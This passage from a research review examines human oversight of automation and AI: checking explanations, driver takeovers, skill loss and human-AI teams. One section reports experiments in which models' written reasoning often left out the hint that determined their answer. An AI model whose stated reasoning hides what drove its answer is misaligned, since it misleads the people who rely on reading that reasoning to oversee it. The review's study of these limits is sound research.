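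- redo every task: r

Checking is better than redoing everything if v is less than (1 − e)r, and better than accepting everything if v is less than e(L − r).

For example, suppose a pharmacist uses a system that calculates doses and is wrong 10% of the time. She loses 60 minutes when she accepts a wrong dose, and recalculating a dose takes ten. If she accepts every dose unchecked, she loses an average of 6 minutes per dose. If an explanation lets her check each dose in two minutes and recalculate only the wrong ones, the average falls to 3. If checking takes seven minutes, the average rises to 8, and she would do better to ignore the explanation. To be worth reading, an explanation must therefore take less effort to check than redoing the task, and must also save time compared with accepting the system's answer unchecked.

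If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the check would have to take less than half a minute to be worthwhile. People have less reason to read explanations as a system improves, which is another form of the automation conundrum. A much longer check is worthwhile when a mistake could kill a patient.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023 in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Earlier studies had often found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. In these experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They also accepted fewer when they could earn more for being right. This suggests that people ignore many explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. The finding matters for proposed rules that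 would require AI systems to provide explanations.

### Confidence, sources and reasoning from language models

Language models can produce an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, people became better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

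The words a model uses to express confidence can therefore help, but only if they match how often it is right. A second source of confidence may also help, such as the traffic-light ratings from other models that Qazi and colleagues tested.

In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit the argument about verification, because a source lets people check a claim and a contradiction is a visible sign of error. A source is less useful if the reader has to search a 300-page document for the relevant sentence, and people who never open it may take its presence as proof.

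Some models also show reasoning before their answer. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models questions with hints and examined cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out something that determined the answer.

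That omission matters most to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave in other cases. The reasoning may still help someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct. For example, a pharmacist can check each step of a dose calculation even if the model reached the number in some other way. But she has to know enough to recognise a wrong step, and that kind of knowledge may have protected the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin-diagnosis study.

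## How well do people take over when automation stops?

Most drivers can put their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of a warning, but they need much longer to understand the traffic and steer steadily. They do worst when the automation fails without warning and leaves them almost no time to act. Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving, and mostly in simulators.

### Supervising a car or waiting for its request

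SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation in levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system (partial automation) steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. With a Level 3 system (conditional automation), the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, such as a loud tone and a message on the dashboard.

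If a van has broken down in a motorway lane, a driver using a Level 2 system has to notice it herself, because the car may never warn her. A driver using a Level 3 system doesn't have to watch the road, so the car has to detect the van early enough for her to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many Level 2 interventions happen without a request to take over. The researchers therefore timed the driver's first action relative to when the system disengaged.

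### Hands first, understanding later

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, a driver who is reading has to notice it, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then regain stable control. Researchers usually stop timing before the last step. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Studies commonly detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its range, so they count a driver as having taken over even if she swerves without checking her mirrors.

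In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath studied how long drivers take to regain full physical and mental control. In a simulator, about 90% of heavily distracted drivers looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirrors and speedometer. So a driver who changes lanes after eight seconds may not know there is a car beside her.

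In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off a simulated car's automation either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. They concluded that drivers take about 15 seconds to resume control, but the car's position in its lane took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A short simulator session is unlikely to have weakened anyone's driving skills, so the delay probably came from drivers being out of the loop.

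### What lengthens a takeover?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Because the studies differed so much, comparisons within the same study are more informative.

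| Difference between conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

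The last two results each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

Drivers with more time may take longer by choice, using it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control. Some studies found that drivers under time pressure reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously, so a quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. Differences in available time also complicate the comparison between levels of automation. Mean takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 at higher levels, but drivers at higher levels tended to have more time and were more often busy with something else.

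The effect of repetition is another example of the first-failure problem. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so the average takeover time probably understates how long a surprised driver needs. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot show how much warning is safe.

*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), which used 753 simulated takeovers, also found strong effects of available time and repetition, as well as traffic density. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added about half a second to takeover time, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. The results may differ because traffic gives drivers more to check but can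 also make the situation more urgent.

### How much warning does a driver need?

A car at 110 km/h travels about 30.6 metres every second. If it keeps that speed until the driver acts, and she then brakes to a stop, the distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the deceleration. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second part is about 78 metres.

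| Takeover time | Distance before she acts | Distance including braking | Warning needed before reaching the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 61 m | 139 m | 4.5 s |
| 5 s | 153 m | 231 m | 7.5 s |
| 10 s | 306 m | 383 m | 12.5 s |

If the car's sensors recognise the van 200 metres away, the driver has about four seconds to take over. In one experiment described by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17. The average driver would stop in time, but takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they followed a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, about 29% of the drivers would need more than four seconds and would hit the van unless they could steer around it.

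Some drivers take far longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to resume control when prompted. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled 785 metres in that time. Some of these drivers may have chosen not to hurry, but a system designed only for the average driver would still give many of them too little time.

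United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems generally give drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping on its own. The car has to keep driving safely in the meantime. A Level 3 system therefore needs to predict its limits several hundred metres ahead or deal with sudden dangers itself.

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed warning time suits every driver. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. They also caution that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, but they do not identify the point at which extra warning starts to do harm.

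### What drivers do while the car drives

A driver's readiness to take over depends partly on what she was doing before the request. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control and with highly automated driving, in which the car also steers.

| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
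|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, as drivers rated it (0–100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

The workload figures come from 32 studies and the task figures from 12. The large difference between the last two columns makes sense because a driver who still has to steer cannot look away for long.

Automation improved situation awareness when drivers used their spare attention to watch their surroundings. In one experiment, 12 military drivers who were told to look for objects spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving manually. But in another, drivers doing visual tasks noticed 63% of sudden roadside events with automation and 77% without it. On a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, although the researchers had told them its steering might fail.

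Warning time made a large difference in emergencies. In one simulator study, when automation failed two seconds before a bend and sounded an alarm only then, none of five drivers stayed on the road. In another, inattentive drivers with five or seven seconds' warning avoided a stationary obstacle, but those with five seconds checked their mirrors less than those with seven.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) compared manual driving with Level 2 systems in a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Unlike the earlier review, it found no overall difference in workload (0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). One reason for the contrast is that the earlier review included systems that drivers did not have to supervise, which spared them that work. The earlier review also drew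 almost entirely on simulator studies and used drivers' own ratings of workload.

Results in the newer meta-analysis also depended on how workload was measured. Drivers rated manual driving as more demanding than automated driving only when they had a second task. They responded more slowly to test signals when using automation, which suggested slightly more workload, although boredom can also slow responses. Experience may explain some of the disagreement, since in one study only people used to Level 2 systems found them less demanding than manual driving.

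The clearest result was that drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation, by about half a standard deviation. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias for this. They also reported that drivers did slightly more side tasks, but this is much less certain, because the increase was large in three simulator samples and not significant in seven samples on real roads. On the road, an experimenter was usually in the car, which may have discouraged drivers from picking up a phone.

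### From the simulator to the road

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared drivers in a simulator with 12 people using Tesla's Autopilot on a motorway. Drivers generally resumed control faster on the road, but times in the two settings were strongly correlated. This supports using simulators to study what makes takeovers slower or faster, but not to predict exactly how long they take.

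Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a distracted car owner would respond.

Even someone paid to watch an automated system can stop watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. The software was designed to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected a danger, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds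 before impact.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the collision and braked after it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and had no adequate way to prevent complacency. Its system relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but warned her far too late for anyone to respond.

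### Can the car make sure the driver is watching?

Uber's car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed its recordings. Driver-monitoring systems check the driver's attention during the drive. Some detect force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading her phone. Others use a camera to track her head and eyes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, rated 14 partial automation systems on their safeguards and gave 11 a poor rating.

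From July 2026, European Union rules require all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who looks down for about 3.5 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 107 metres in that time, so the warning limits long distractions without preventing short ones.

Drivers may also learn to respond to attention warnings without paying more attention. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people used Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, but they adapted to the timing of the warnings and went on doing other things.

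Crash records suggest that inattention is a greater problem than slow reactions. In an investigation of Autopilot that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed in 2024, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data. Most drivers who were paying attention could have acted in that time. Like Endsley's 88% for airline accidents, however, this figure is a share of crashes, so it leaves out the times when drivers took over successfully.

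Insurers' data give no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation examined Nissan and BMW cars. Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes of some kinds, but the reduction also appeared on slower roads, where drivers were unlikely to be using the automation. Other improvements to the cars may therefore explain the reduction.

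Later regulatory data do not settle the question. In 2025 the regulator stepped up its investigation of Ford's hands-free system and opened one into about 2.9 million Teslas, but such investigations do not produce a crash rate. That June it also stopped requiring companies to report some less serious crashes involving partial automation, which makes comparisons over time harder.

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. In January 2025, a partnership between carmakers and the regulator reported that the technology had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%, in a study of 98 million vehicles. Emergency braking leaves drivers in control until a collision is close, so they have no reason to stop watching the road and nothing to take over if the system fails to act.

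## Do people lose skills when a system does the work?

People can lose a skill when a system does the work, but the evidence is stronger that beginners who rely on a system fail to learn it. In randomised experiments, learners who let an AI system do a task often understood less afterwards. Studies of experienced people are harder to interpret. They suggest that pilots keep their hand-flying skills better than their thinking skills, and the findings on doctors conflict.

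### Three effects that look alike

Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps normally calculate doses, but one night the calculator stops working and three nurses each get a dose wrong. The first calculated doses well for years but has forgotten how. The second trained on these pumps and never learned. The third knows how, but isn't concentrating because she is used to the pump catching her mistakes. Although the errors look the same, the first nurse needs practice, the second needs teaching, and the third needs a reason to pay attention.

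Researchers need a different test for each effect.

| Effect | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Test skilled people without the system, let a random half use it for months, then remove it and test everyone again |
| Never acquiring a skill | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the system, then test everyone without it |
| Paying less attention | Test skilled people who are used to having the system, then give them a strong reason to concentrate and see whether they recover at once |

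Few studies of experienced workers meet the standard in the first row, because employers rarely let researchers decide who uses a new system.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

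The researchers first tested hand-eye skills. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away), with different amounts of automation. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The group still flew fairly well without these aids. On the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 10% of cases, compared with 2% when the autopilot flew, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with speed during the busy missed approach.

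The pilots did worse at the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, nearly all could still operate the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one pilot made at least one of the errors the researchers recorded.

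The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Wrong airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

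The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. With the airspeed fault, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

Bainbridge predicted that both physical skill and knowledge would fade, and these results support her prediction about knowledge more strongly. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported the same pattern in 1971. In their experiment, people trained in instrument flying kept most of their control skills after four months without flying, but got significantly worse at procedures and other mental tasks.

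The 1971 study measured the same people before and after the break, but Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, and the thinking tasks may have been harder. But all 16 pilots said they had practised radio navigation thoroughly in their original training, so most had probably learned it once.

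Inattention may explain some of the errors. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does may lose the skill of doing it themselves. But pilots who daydream more may also concentrate less during a test, and so make more errors without having lost any skill.

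### Did AI make Polish doctors worse?

The best-known medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was then on or off depending on the date. The study covered 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

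| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

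But the study had no centres that went without AI, so other changes over the same months could explain the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

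Workload also rose, from 795 examinations to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking for growths. Something else also seems to have changed, because the rate for examinations with AI was lower than the rate before the centres had AI, although that difference was not significant after adjustment.

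Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not lost their skill. They averaged more than 27 years of experience and stayed in practice by doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues discount other effects of time because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same argument counts against a rapid loss of skill. They explain the fall by arguing that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off, which would be a problem of attention.

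Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
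|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%. The inexperienced doctors may have improved with time, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That would not explain why the doctors in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, showed no decline in their detection rate without AI, since they also worked both with and without it. The study was not randomised, and the same team wrote in a letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, that differences between the deskilling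 studies rule out firm conclusions.

### Learning with a language model

Language models can do a beginner's whole exercise, so how well someone performs with the tool may be a poor measure of what they have learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in a classroom trial published in 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version, or only their usual materials. The tutoring version gave hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving away the answer.

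During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both versions helped students learn.

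In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

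The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Some of its members spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, participants knew a quiz would follow. Programmers with a deadline and no quiz might make even less effort to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study does not show how much either group remembered later.

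Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked conceptual questions, asked for explanations along with code, or had the assistant write code and then worked to understand it. Average scores for these three patterns ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% for the patterns in which people left more of the thinking to the assistant. People who generated code first and studied it afterwards scored highest. But people chose their own approach, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The groups were also small, averaging about four people each, because only 26 people were divided among the six patterns.

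AI agents that edit code directly leave even less for the learner to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computing students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used such an agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their own code much less well. Those who pasted in the instructions as a prompt or accepted edits automatically were especially likely to do badly on the comprehension questions.

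All the students then had to add features to their programs with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others, probably because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. A manager who tested only whether employees could extend their programs might miss the gap in understanding.

The effect over years of work is less clear. Two studies asked developers about their experience with AI but did not test their skills. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers reported reading documentation and stepping through code with a debugger less when they used AI, and more often losing track of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they found and fixed bugs about as much as before. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned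 Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI tended to be shallower.

### Does lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Some lost skills do not matter. Shen and Tamkin, for instance, expect programmers to have less need to remember exact syntax because AI can supply it. But a loss is harmless only if the tool is available whenever people need it, is reliable enough to leave few mistakes, and produces output that people can check without the lost skill.

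In a hypothetical example, a doctor working alone diagnoses 90% of cases correctly. After years with a diagnostic aid, she would get only 70% right without it. She would also catch only a tenth of the aid's mistakes, down from half when she still had her skill.

| | Aid right in 88% of cases | Aid right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who has kept her skill | 94.0% correct | 99.5% correct |
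| Doctor who has lost her skill | 89.2% correct | 99.1% correct |

The doctor who has lost her skill does slightly worse with the weaker aid than she once did alone, even if the aid never breaks down. With the better aid, losing her skill lowers her performance by only 0.4 percentage points.

An occasional breakdown hardly changes the average. If the better aid is unavailable one day in 100, the doctor who has lost her skill still gets about 98.8% of cases right. But a breakdown affects every doctor in the hospital at once. If they all have her level of skill and see 200 patients that day, they will make about 60 wrong diagnoses instead of 20. A hospital might be able to postpone routine cases, but a pilot whose automation fails has to keep flying the aircraft.

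Constant access to AI does not necessarily make up for lost skill. If AI caused the whole decline in colonoscopy detection in Poland, leaving it on all the time would have produced a detection rate of about 25%, still below the original 28%. Results in the United States were better. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at Veterans Health Administration facilities that received an AI device, while it fell slightly at other facilities. That supports using the device, but does not show how well those doctors would do without it.

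For programmers, the main weakness of the argument is that they still need to check the tool's work. The quiz in Shen and Tamkin's study tested skills that people use to judge AI-written code, and the blog Engineer's Codex reports that the largest gap was in finding errors. Programmers may need to correct less code as the tools improve, but a company still needs some people who can recognise mistakes. Without them, it will not know whether the tool is reliable enough for everyone else to stop checking.

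### What keeps skills alive?

The most direct remedy is to do the work by hand from time to time. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 airline pilots in a simulator and found that recent flying experience was related to how well they handled the aircraft manually. The researchers did not assign the practice, though, so pilots who were already better may have chosen to fly by hand more often.

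Casner and colleagues found no clear link between recent practice and performance among their 16 pilots. Their results also suggest that pilots need practice in navigation more than in steering by hand. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows a route worked out by the computer gets no practice in navigation. None of the 16 practised navigating by radio beacons alone, even occasionally. Rules that limit how long pilots can go without flying do not solve this problem, because airline pilots fly often but leave the navigation to the computer.

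Training for faults can also be too narrow. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may train for only a few familiar failures. In a 2013 study by Casner and two colleagues, pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Airlines could therefore vary the faults and their timing. Casner and colleagues also propose that pilots follow the automation more actively, but they question whether people can keep this up with a system that rarely fails.

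For people who are still learning, there is stronger evidence for changing the tool than for telling them to use it carefully. In the randomized Turkish trial, the tutor prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. But students who used the tutor did no better on the exam than those who practiced without AI, even though they scored much higher while using it.

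## Do the findings hold for machine learning and AI agents?

So far, people miss errors by AI systems much as they missed errors by older automation, and they are often confident when they miss them. The older measures and remedies transfer less well, because many depend on knowing what a system will do and what a right answer looks like. Evidence on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, is very new and comes mostly from programming.

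### How an AI system differs from an autopilot

Engineers specify an autopilot's behaviour, so Sarter and Woods could ask pilots to name the three ways out of a mode and mark their answers. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can write a complete list of what it will do. Users should therefore lose track of AI systems even more than they did of older automation. Teaching them how the system works, the usual remedy, should help less, although they can still learn what its typical errors look like.

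AI systems also change with each update. Suppose a new version of a diagnostic aid is right in 95% of cases instead of 85%, but is worse at detecting one rare disease. A doctor who judges it by the old version will trust it too little in general and too much on that disease. Lee and Moray's finding that trust lags behind performance should matter more for systems that change this way, and a trust score that was well calibrated before an update may no longer be valid after it.

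Fluent output can also make a language model's errors harder to notice. The findings on automation bias should therefore apply more strongly to language models, and the trial with physicians in Pakistan is consistent with this.

Many AI tasks are open-ended and have no instant check. A program, for example, may meet nine requirements and fail a tenth that nobody thought to test. Researchers can count the hits and false alarms of a blood pressure alarm because the patient's pressure has either fallen or not. Measures such as d′ and the 70% reliability rule do not apply when a task has no clear right answer. The advice to check the raw data is also harder to follow, because nobody has listed which data would settle the question.

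Most AI users have no training, so results from airline pilots are a weaker guide to their behaviour, and experiments on students may be a better one. The lumberjack effect appeared mainly among students, so it could be more relevant to chatbots than to nuclear control rooms.

### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that Bainbridge's problems all apply to AI and that learning systems add five more.

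| Claim | Main evidence cited | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent, so people must make up for its failings | Errors by early-2023 ChatGPT and by machine vision | Whether this is true of later systems |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Pilots' trouble with older automation; a research programme in which people formed wrong ideas of AI systems and kept them | Whether people understand a system less after it changes |
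| The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its failings | 37 studies in which people judged their own awareness poorly; a survey of Tesla drivers | Whether greater capability causes the problem |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Biased hiring and face-recognition systems; studies of how advice sways decisions | Whether people catch fewer biased answers from a more intelligent system |
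| The more natural the AI's language, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness | A test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics | Whether people would have believed fewer of them in another format |

In four of these claims, more of one thing leads to less of another. To test them, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in capability, adaptiveness or style, and most of the evidence Endsley cites does not come from such comparisons. The ChatGPT test examined the chatbot's output and did not measure what readers believed. In the Tesla survey, 46% of drivers said Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported more complacency, but these were the drivers' own impressions.

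Some later work helps fill the gap. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate, which supports the last claim. The first claim, that ChatGPT can only rephrase information and predict likely words, is the most outdated. It poorly describes agents that write programs, run them and correct the errors.

### Do people and AI do better together?

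Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguished augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, in which the combination also beats the AI alone. They found augmentation on average, but not synergy.

In October 2026 the same team released an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

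| Comparison | 2024 (95% confidence interval) | 2026 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The numbers are values of Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations, as in Schaefer and colleagues' meta-analysis of trust. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ people,

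g = (difference in averages / standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

With 20 people in each group, the small-sample correction reduces a difference of 0.5 standard deviations to a g of 0.49. At a g of 0.64, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time.

These averages are a poor guide to how any particular system will perform, because results differed between experiments far more than chance would explain. In the 2024 synergy results, about 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Some of it depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

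The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain in creative work was not (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). That gain rested on only 34 results, so it is promising but not established.

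The choice of studies limits the conclusions too. To measure synergy, an experiment has to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which excludes work that neither can do alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result is mostly about advice rather than delegating work to an agent. The analysis also compares the combined score with the higher of the two solo scores, which chance can inflate, so the true shortfall may be a little smaller.

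Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results included the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. The two confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the figures do not show that combinations have got worse since 2024.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from searching 15,495 records to copying out the statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different family of models, found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if one paper in ten contained an error, a random sample of 30 would have a 4% chance of showing none.

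### How a weaker judge lowers accuracy

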